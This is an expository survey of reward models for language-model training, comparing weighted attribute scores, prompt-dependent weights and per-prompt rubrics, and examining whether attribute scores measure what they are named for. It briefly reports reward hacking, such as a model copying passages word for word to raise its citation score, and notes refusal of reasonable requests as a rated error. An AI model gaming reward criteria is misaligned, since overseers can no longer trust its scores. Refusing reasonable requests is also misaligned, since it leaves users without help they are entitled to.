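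The drawback is that a single yes-or-no judgment can now determine the whole reward. If the scorer wrongly marks a good answer as unsafe, the answer receives the lowest reward, whereas an error of one point on coherence changes the reward by 0.45. If all the answers in a set fail, they all receive −2, so reinforcement learning gets no guidance from them.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, chooses new weights for each prompt because they consider fixed weights "too rigid". They want safety to dominate when a prompt might draw out a dangerous answer, but helpfulness to decide when a user asks for help with a math problem, since safety hardly matters there.

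Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained their reward model's 19 attribute outputs on eight datasets, with every rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Five outputs predict the human ratings in the original HelpSteer data, five predict GPT-4's ratings of answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, and one predicts whether an answer is safe. The rest cover other attributes, including the style and readability of code. Similar attributes have separate outputs because GPT-4 and the human raters followed different instructions, so helpfulness appears twice.

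The 19 named scores come from a black-box reward model with eight billion parameters. The model was frozen and only its head was fitted, which took so little computation that it ran on an ordinary processor. Each score is therefore a weighted sum of internal numbers that the black-box model had already learned to compute.

A second component, the gating network, reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it on ten sets of pairwise comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the ratings and weights are all small, the formula needs a scaling factor, which starts at 100. *reward-lens* reports that the average gap between ArmoRM's rewards for two answers ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 depending on the kind of pair, compared with 4 to 10 for Skywork-Reward. Without scaling, a gap of 0.02 gives the higher-scoring answer a 50.5% predicted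 chance of being preferred, and multiplying the gap by 100 raises that to 88%.

The rule against negative weights creates a problem with length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so any mixture of them would favour long answers, and the gating network cannot subtract verbosity to compensate. ArmoRM corrects each score beforehand:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback answers. With ordinary correlation, λ is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two scores' spreads. If helpfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity and both are equally spread out, λ is 0.5, and an answer whose verbosity score is 0.4 above average loses 0.2 from its helpfulness score. (ArmoRM uses a correlation of ranks, which has no such simple formula.)

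The corrected score measures how much more helpful an answer is than expected for its length, rather than helpfulness itself. The correction uses the same λ for every prompt, so ArmoRM deducts as much for length from a detailed historical explanation as from a rambling reply to a yes-or-no question.

*reward-lens* offers some indirect evidence that the two designs work differently internally. On pairs of answers that differ in verbosity, the gap between the two answers' rewards formed about 68% of the way through ArmoRM's network on average, with wide variation between pairs, and 93% of the way through Skywork-Reward's, with little variation. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's changing weights. The two models also differ in their training data and in how their developers built them, so testing that explanation would require switching off only the gating network.

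### Benchmark results in 2024 and since

RewardBench was the standard benchmark when these models appeared. It groups its cases into ordinary chat, harder chat (comparing a great answer with a good one), safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. The figures below are from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, whose overall score also includes older preference datasets at half weight.

| Reward model, 2024 | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
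|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 86.3 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Black-box model that ArmoRM started from, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

With the older datasets excluded, the 340B model scored 92.0%, the highest on the leaderboard in June 2024. ArmoRM came close with about a fortieth of the parameters and beat the black-box model it started from by more than five points. That gain doesn't show that changing the weights from prompt to prompt helps, because ArmoRM also learned from much new data, including 80,000 pairs of mathematical reasoning steps. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights, which would isolate the effect of the gating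 network.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training. The field has since moved to harder tests. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected new prompts from people, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. They report that its scores correlate highly with language models' performance after training.

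Part of that drop comes from the format. Most RewardBench 2 cases pair one good answer with three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The 2024 scores of ArmoRM and the Nvidia models therefore don't show where they would rank on the newer benchmark.

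*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 to compare judges that are language models prompted to follow written criteria, without trained output heads. It set aside 100 cases from each of five categories for developing the judges' instructions and tested the judges only on the remaining 1,263, which avoids the weakness in Nvidia's choice of weights.

### Weights for each community

The same attribute can matter more to some people than to others. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar et al., 2025) studied this on Reddit, where communities (subreddits) have distinct norms and votes on comments record what members liked. Its 19 attributes are nine style features, such as humour, formality and verbosity, and ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and achievement.

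Each attribute has its own scorer, a model with one billion parameters trained without human ratings. To make the training data, Llama 3 405B rewrote real comments at five levels of an attribute such as supportiveness while keeping the meaning the same. The scorer then learned to tell the levels apart. On rewritten comments not used in training, the scorers picked the higher level at least 98% of the time, which shows that they can detect supportiveness as the large model writes it.

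The preference model then combines these scorers through attention, which gives each of the 19 attributes a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Averaging the weights over a community's comments gives its profile. The heaviest attributes were verbosity and stimulation in r/AskHistorians, and sarcasm and directness in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following foolish orders to the letter.

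The table gives the share of comment pairs in which each model correctly predicted which comment got more votes. Li and colleagues trained every model except GPT-4o on 2022 data, and they only prompted GPT-4o.

| Model | Accuracy, 45 communities | Accuracy, January 2023 comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | n/a |
| Reward model trained on votes | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| The same, with information on timing | 83.7% | 68.0% |
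| The same, with attribute scores added as text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

PrefPalette's headline result is a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, or 27 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from learning from the votes, and adding attributes raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Style features helped much more in r/humor, where accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%.

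PrefPalette is much less transparent than a weighted sum of scores. Its weights multiply the scorers' internal states, which are long lists of unnamed numbers, and it adds the result to a black-box representation of the comment. During training, it hides the attributes more and more often, up to 80% of the time, so that the finished model can work without them. A developer who deploys it without them gets a black-box reward model that learned with the help of attributes but no longer uses the weights. The paper's examples also list the same attribute figures for every pair from a given community (7.80 for stimulation in r/humor, for instance), so those figures cannot explain why one comment beat another.

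Li and colleagues checked the weights against human judgment. Four annotators compared 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments on each of three attributes, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the community's votes. For verbosity, the researchers counted characters instead.

| Attribute | Community | PrefPalette's weight | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.12 |
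| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | High | 0.10 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.04 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | Low | −0.06 |
| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | Low | −0.06 |

The order matches PrefPalette's prediction, and Li and colleagues conclude that the check validates the weights. The sample and the correlations are too small to support that conclusion. With 100 pairs, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so the result for stimulation cannot be distinguished from no relationship. Even a true correlation of 0.12 would account for under 2% of the variation in votes. The check also assumes that the community likes heavily weighted attributes, but attention weights have no sign, and sarcasm might get a heavy weight because the community dislikes it.

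### What a weighted sum assumes

Even when its weights vary by prompt or community, a weighted sum assumes that the attributes are preferentially independent, meaning that which level of one attribute a person prefers does not depend on the levels of the others. Someone who prefers more detail, for example, must prefer it whatever the answer's other attributes are. In their 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out this condition for representing someone's preferences as a sum of separate values.

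Raters can easily violate this. Suppose they value detail in a correct answer but find a wrong answer worse when it is detailed. The table shows the values they give four answers, along with the least-squares fit of a weighted sum of correctness and detail.

| Answer | Value to raters | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and detailed | 10 | 8.75 |
| Correct and brief | 7 | 8.25 |
| Wrong and brief | 2 | 0.75 |
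| Wrong and detailed | 0 | 1.25 |

The sum gives a weight of 7.5 to correctness and 0.5 to detail, so it ranks the wrong, detailed answer above the wrong, brief one. No other weights would rank all four answers correctly, because the weight on detail would have to be positive to put the detailed answer first when both are correct and negative to put the brief answer first when both are wrong. Rescaling the detail score doesn't help, because the same score would still have to raise the reward in one pair and lower it in the other.

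An overall accuracy figure can hide this failure, because the sum ranks five of the six pairs of answers correctly. The weight on detail also becomes hard to interpret. Suppose the training data compare only detailed with brief answers, in 70 pairs where both answers are correct and 30 where both are wrong, and raters always choose as the table implies. Logistic regression then gives detail a weight of 0.85, purely because of the 70–30 split, and the model ranks all 30 pairs of wrong answers backwards. In HelpSteer2, verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, which could mean that raters didn't care about length, or that they rewarded it in some answers and punished it in others.

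### What prompt-dependent weights repair

ArmoRM's approach helps when an attribute's importance depends on the question, because a network that reads the prompt can set the weights. For example, it can give more weight to brevity for a yes-or-no question about a song and to detail for a question about the causes of a war.

The gating network does not help with the four answers in the table if they all respond to the same prompt. It sets its weights from the prompt alone, so the answers share one weight on detail and the contradiction returns. Prompt-dependent weights can avoid the contradiction only where the prompt is enough to predict whether the answers are likely to be correct. For example, detail could have a positive weight on an easy question that the language model always gets right and a negative weight on a hard one that it always gets wrong. But ArmoRM's gating network cannot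 output a negative weight.

The direct repair is to add a term for the combination. With correctness and detail each scored 0 or 1, the formula

R = 2 + 5 × correct − 2 × detailed + 5 × (correct × detailed)

gives exactly 10, 7, 2 and 0. Detail is now worth −2 in a wrong answer and +3 in a correct one, which a person can still read. This becomes difficult with more attributes, since five have 10 possible pairs and ArmoRM's 19 have 171.

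PrefPalette computes its weights from the comment as well as the post, so it could in principle learn such combinations without listing them. But two answers to the same prompt can then have different weights, and the gap between their rewards no longer divides cleanly by attribute. In the example, such a model could give detail a weight of +3 for the correct answer and −2 for the wrong one. If both answers are detailed, detail accounts for 5 points of the 10-point gap, even though the answers do not differ in detail.

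ArmoRM avoids that problem because both answers to a prompt share the same weights. Anyone can list the 19 weights for a prompt and see how much each attribute contributed to the difference between the two rewards, but not why the gating network produced those weights. By its published dimensions, the network has about 6.3 million parameters, while a compositional preference model has fourteen weights, so the argument that having few parameters makes a model robust does not apply to ArmoRM's network. ArmoRM is also harder to correct. Someone who thinks a fixed weighted sum gives safety too little weight can raise one number, but in ArmoRM they would have to retrain the network or override its weights on every prompt.

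Averaging the weights over many prompts gives a shorter but possibly false description of how the network scores responses. If the network gave safety a weight of 0.9 on one prompt in ten and 0.1 on the rest, the average would be 0.18, a weight it never used.

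## Rubrics written for each prompt

ArmoRM and PrefPalette change how much each attribute counts, but both use 19 attributes that researchers fixed in advance. With a rubric, a person or a language model instead writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and the reward depends on which of them an answer meets.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rubric for a medical question. The user asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (blood that is too acidic) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric's seven criteria include applying the formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why only a partial correction is safe.

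Hardly any of these criteria would make sense for another prompt. The scorer also usually answers yes or no to each criterion instead of giving a mark from 1 to 10. The rubric's writer usually sets the weights, for example by deciding that the dose matters more than the working, instead of deriving them from people's choices. A developer therefore needs no preference data, but without it can't check whether the weights match what people prefer.

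Shan and Shao place Constitutional AI at the opposite extreme. This method, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, applies one set of written principles to every prompt. In some experiments, criteria written for each prompt worked better. Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model on a fixed list of criteria such as "response is concise", and it did worse than models trained on rubrics for each prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail, and those written for the individual query were the most accurate at distinguishing a good answer from a deliberately worse one.

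General criteria are still useful. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed that a language model trained on prompt-specific checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of answering. To every checklist, they added a maximum-weight criterion that the response should address the request directly and suit its context.

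### The reward formula

A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine them as follows:

R = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (total of all absolute weights)

Suppose a user asks how to test whether a reaction gives off carbon dioxide, and the rubric has four criteria:

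- The answer says that limewater turns milky (weight 5).
- It explains that calcium carbonate forms (3).
- It says to bubble the gas through the limewater (2).
- It adds chemistry that the question doesn't call for (−4).

An answer that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or 0.79. An empty answer still scores 4/14, or 0.29, because it contains no needless chemistry.

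The prompt comes from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a different formula. It subtracts the weights of the faults in an answer and divides by the sum of the positive weights only, which is 10 here, so an empty answer scores 0.

| Answer | Credit for avoiding faults | Penalty for committing them |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, no fault | 0.79 | 0.70 |
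| Meets all three positive criteria, commits the fault | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Empty | 0.29 | 0 |
| Meets only the third criterion, commits the fault | 0.14 | −0.20 |

The two formulas always rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, because the first score equals 10 times the second, plus 4, all divided by 14. Several of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the difference between the formulas, so they are often interchangeable in training.

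The free 4/14 matters when a developer averages scores across prompts or compares them with a threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, keep an answer as a training example only if it scores above 0.6. With that rule, the second answer in the table would pass under one formula and just fail under the other. (Their own rubrics have only positive weights, so for them the formulas agree.)

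They dropped negative criteria after comparing two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The version trained on positive criteria alone scored 66.2, and the version trained with negative criteria as well scored 63.2. They attribute the gap to the scorer, which judges negative criteria less accurately. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference, scoring 37.2% on a HealthBench subset with or without negative criteria.

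Criteria that describe faults are also easy to word badly. In their weighted-sum version, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed weights with one value per label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the fault earns the 0.9. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes the fault itself, which is failing to mention the risk of giving the full dose. An answer could apply the formula, use the patient's data and recommend all 780 milliequivalents at once without a warning. It would meet criteria worth 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, for a reward of 0.32. If the scorer reads the pitfall literally, the missing warning earns another 0.9 and raises the reward to 0.49.

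Even 0.32 is generous for an overdose, so the dose is a natural candidate for a hard constraint.

The sizes of the weights may not matter much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that set each criterion's importance, the trained model scored 38.8%, slightly more than the 37.2% it scored with labels. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every criterion the same weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets.

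### Variations in scoring

Some systems score each criterion on a scale instead of marking it yes or no. Viswanathan and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B, rate from 0 to 100 how well an answer met each criterion, and averaged 25 sampled ratings per criterion. For criteria that code could check exactly, such as including a required word, they also had the model write a small program and averaged its result with the model's rating. Grading two answers to each of 130,000 prompts took about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

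In the best-performing version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one mark from 1 to 10, instead of computing a weighted sum over the criteria. This version scored higher than the weighted sum, which they call potentially brittle. But a single mark doesn't show which criteria an answer failed, so the method loses much of the interpretability that makes rubrics attractive.

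### Where the criteria come from

The easiest way to write a rubric is to have a language model read the prompt and list what a good answer should do. Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that such criteria tend to be generic, invented or unrelated to what answers contain. Viswanathan and colleagues add that the criteria can merely repeat the instruction.

Gunjal and colleagues instead gave the language model a reference answer along with the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics this way for about 20,000 medical questions, and its o3-mini did so for about 20,000 science questions. The models were told to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric but averaged only 7.5. The method depends on having a good reference answer, which many open-ended prompts lack.

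Viswanathan and colleagues made checklists without reference answers. Four small models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answered each prompt with varying success, and Qwen2.5-72B then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these checklists by hand with ones written from the prompt alone. On 50 prompts, they preferred the failure-based checklists 56% of the time and the prompt-only ones 38% of the time. They also judged the failure-based checklists more comprehensive (82% against 74%), but GPT-4o, grading a larger set, rated them less comprehensive (65% against 69%). Training with the failure-based checklists gave better results than training with the prompt-only ones on two of three instruction-following benchmarks and equal results on the third.

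*RubricHub* combines these approaches in a pipeline that covers about 110,000 prompts. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a candidate rubric given an example answer, and another step merges the candidates and removes duplicates. The last step compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever separates an excellent answer from an exceptional one. For example, it might add a criterion about edge cases and running time to a rubric that checks whether code is correct. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average.

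Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one go gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Adding example answers and written principles raised the score to 63.8. Merging several models' rubrics then raised it to 65.0, and using the harder criteria raised it to 66.2.

All these rubrics stay the same while the language model changes. Rezaei and colleagues argue that no rubric written beforehand can anticipate what the model will start doing during training. They have o3-mini compare an answer from the model being trained with one from an earlier version, note differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turn them into new weighted criteria. Doing this for eight pairs per prompt and merging the overlaps leaves about eight extra criteria. In the carbon dioxide example, a rubric with only the limewater criterion gives full marks to an answer that digresses into the solubility of calcium carbonate,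 a problem that comparison with a more focused answer reveals.

Rubrics can also change during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 used search results to write initial criteria, which stayed in the rubric throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read the model's latest reports and added criteria for new strengths and common faults, such as copying passages word for word to improve the citation score. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

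To keep the list short, the method deletes added criteria on which all reports score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. A criterion that every report meets has no effect in GRPO, so deleting it changes nothing at that step. But it could still be important, and the model could later stop meeting it without losing reward until GPT-4.1 detected the failure and wrote the criterion again.

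Yang and colleagues compared several ways of generating rubrics, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the generator and GPT-4.1-mini as the scorer. They measured how often the rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written directly from the prompt did so 70.1% of the time. Two methods that write finer checklists reached 71.0% and 73.0%, and two that refine the criteria step by step reached 74.0% and 72.1%. Three generators that other researchers had trained to write rubrics did worse than direct prompting, at 63.9% to 68.5%, but these were much smaller models. Yang and colleagues' method, which attacks a rubric with bad answers and repairs it, reached 77.1%.

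### Gains over plain judge scores and reward models

*Rubrics as Rewards* reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with a version trained on plain scores from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning that model's preferences. The GPQA-Diamond gain is much smaller but is safer evidence, because it hardly depends on a judge.

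A second experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, makes it possible to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reward in training | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Mark guided by a generated rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric added 7.8. The rubric and the reference answer seem to supply some of the same information about what a correct answer contains. In this table, the rubric alone beats the reference answer alone by 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms the judge with a reference answer.

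Viswanathan and colleagues tested their title's claim that checklists beat reward models. They sampled pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had each method choose the better one, and trained the model on those choices with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers satisfy stated requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests, and their figures are win rates against GPT-4.

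| What chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B, a black-box model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

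Checklists did best on the three benchmarks that test stated requirements, as expected, since those benchmarks grade answers much as a checklist does. On general requests, Skywork-Reward did slightly better than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM also beat them. The title's claim therefore holds for instruction following but not for chat in general. Checklists were the only method that improved on the starting model on every benchmark.

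The comparison with the same 72-billion-parameter judge is cleaner, and the checklists did better on all five. One example suggests why. For a prompt that asked for a Spanish translation, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a perfect translation and garbled text in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

Checklists were worse than reward models at predicting preferences on RewardBench. They chose the better answer in 71.4% of safety cases, compared with 90.5% for ArmoRM, and in 88.5% of reasoning cases, compared with 97.3%. As with other reward models, accuracy on RewardBench is weak evidence of how useful a method is for training.

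### Comparisons with much larger models

Li, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, on their rubrics and reported a score of 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 46.7 for the standard Qwen3-14B without its reasoning mode. But they ran the reinforcement learning separately for each subject, so the 69.3 comes from a model specialized in medicine, and they took the GPT-5 score from published results. Their science version scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-5 scored 85.7.

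Their comparison with earlier rubrics is more useful because it changes only the criteria. They trained the same 14B model twice on the *Rubrics as Rewards* medical questions. It scored 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with rubrics from the new pipeline. Comparing this 62.1 with the HealthBench scores in the thirties from Gunjal and colleagues would be misleading, because they used a smaller, older model and a different scorer. Shan and Shao give the same warning about rubric studies generally and decline to rank methods by their published numbers.

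*DR Tulu* was competitive with OpenAI's Deep Research, averaging 65.6 to its 64.9 over four benchmarks of long research answers. It won by 8.7 points on a benchmark of scientific literature reviews and lost narrowly on the other three. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points over those of the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct format, searching and citations, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the evolving rubrics alone.

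### Human-written and generated rubrics

Every HealthBench prompt comes with criteria from physicians, so generated rubrics can be compared with them directly. Gunjal and colleagues reached 34.8% by training on the physicians' criteria, 35.9% with rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics it wrote without them. The rubrics written with reference answers thus matched the physicians' criteria. A one-point gap means little, because what appears to be the same o3-mini setup scored 37.2% in another of their experiments.

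The size of the model that wrote the rubrics made little difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and those from GPT-4o led to 34.2%.

Rezaei and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human-written rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of prompts that came with such rubrics, one of everyday requests and one of expert science questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored responses against the rubrics, and o3-mini was the plain judge. o3-mini also wrote its own rubrics for the same prompts. The last column of the table shows results for the models trained on science questions, and the other columns show results for those trained on everyday requests.

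| Reward in training | Score on held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Plain judge score | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
| Generated rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus criteria added in training | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

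The human-written rubrics beat the generated ones on seven of the study's nine measures, while the generated ones did only slightly better than a plain judge score overall. The first column favours the human-written rubrics because the held-out rubrics follow the same annotation rules. The AlpacaEval win rates don't have that bias. Training on human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappears once the benchmark corrects for length, so most of the improvement apparently came with longer answers.

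Criteria added during training did better, with a gain of about two points after the correction. Rezaei and colleagues report that a single method raised the ordinary win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% and the corrected one from 28.0% to 31.5%. But the two final figures come from different variants, one that compares the model's answers with those of its previous version and one that compares them with those of the original model. The variant that reached 55.0% had a corrected win rate of 30.4%.

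## Whether a score measures what its name says

Developers describe attribute-based reward models as interpretable, which can mean three different things. The rule that combines the scores can be easy to understand, as a weighted sum is. The attributes can have understandable names, such as "factuality". And the scores can measure what those names say, so that more factual answers get higher factuality scores. Most of the arguments for these models depend on the third property, which is the hardest to establish.

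A linear formula shows how attribute scores combine into a reward, but not whether each score measures the attribute it is named after. Anyone can verify that GPT-3.5's factuality score of 1.69 for the Java sentence, times a weight of 0.187, adds 0.32 to the reward. But the 1.69 comes from a language model whose own workings are opaque. Accuracy at predicting preferences doesn't show that the score measures factuality either. If someone swapped the labels "factuality" and "readability" after scoring, every reward and prediction would stay the same, but the explanation of the reward would be wrong.

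Helpfulness poses a different problem, because its score can match its name and still explain little. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness means overall quality, which is nearly the judgment that the reward model is supposed to explain. Learning that an answer won because it was more helpful therefore adds little to knowing that it won. The same overlap makes helpfulness a good predictor. Go and colleagues found that using helpfulness alone won nearly as many contests as using all fourteen attributes.

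An attribute explains a preference only if a person could judge it without first deciding which answer is better. A person can judge whether an answer mentions limewater this way, but not whether it is helpful. A developer could drop helpfulness, refit the weights and see how accurately the remaining attributes predict preferences. This check works only if the scorer's overall opinion of an answer doesn't also influence the other scores, as it often does with human raters.

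### Factual errors as crowdworkers see them

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 texts that summarized news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. Crowdworkers marked which of ten types of error each text contained: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person or offering things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

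Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall ratings from the errors with a Lasso regression, which drops predictors that contribute little. Each error's weight is an estimate of how much that error lowers the overall rating. The regression kept six of the ten errors. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual mistakes and misrepresentation of the request had much smaller ones. The four errors it dropped were also the rarest.

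The researchers conclude that overall ratings under-represent factuality. Labeling errors may also explain the low weight, because random errors in a predictor shrink its weight in a regression, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Raters may care more about accuracy than the weight suggests but fail to notice the mistakes.

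To check whether crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly gave these responses bad marks for relevance. But they also marked them as having more factual mistakes and more self-contradictions, although the instructions said that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. This is a halo effect, in which the overall impression of a bad answer affects separate judgments. The marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse, perhaps because those errors are easier to see.

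In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers marked 300 themselves as a stand-in for experts. The table gives the percentage of texts with a factual mistake, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the language model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
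|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many mistakes as the researchers did in texts produced with no special instruction, less than a tenth as many in assertive texts, and more than half as many in cautious texts. Crowdworkers thought the cautious texts were the least accurate, while the researchers found them the most accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

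Hosking and colleagues' own percentages come from small groups of texts. The percentages are consistent with counts of 12 in 59 ordinary texts, 14 in 57 assertive ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the rise from ordinary to assertive amounts to about two texts. The researchers also concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their marks and the crowdworkers' on ordinary texts is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

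Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. A reward model trained to score "factuality" from ratings like these would probably give confident writing higher factuality scores, and a developer inspecting those scores would see nothing wrong.

Asking raters about separate attributes can also change their overall rating. Overall scores from the people who had checked for errors correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than scores from people who had not. In HelpSteer2, the same raters graded both helpfulness and correctness, so part of the high correlation between the two scores may come from the rating procedure.

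### Language models as attribute scorers

Language models agree on most attributes but much less on accuracy. In *JudgeProfile*, two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness and 89.2% on hallucination rate, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy.

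Agreement differed by 25 points between hallucination rate and factual accuracy, though most people would expect the two to be nearly the same attribute. The judges may take the two names to mean different things. Or the counted verdicts on hallucination may come only from obvious cases, because the study dropped any verdict that changed when the two answers swapped places.

Judges can agree with each other and still all be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models' ratings with human ratings on nine sets of texts, including a sample of HelpSteer2. On that sample, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human grade exactly in 39.2% of cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 46.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 54.6%. A baseline that always gives the same grade matched it in 60.0%.

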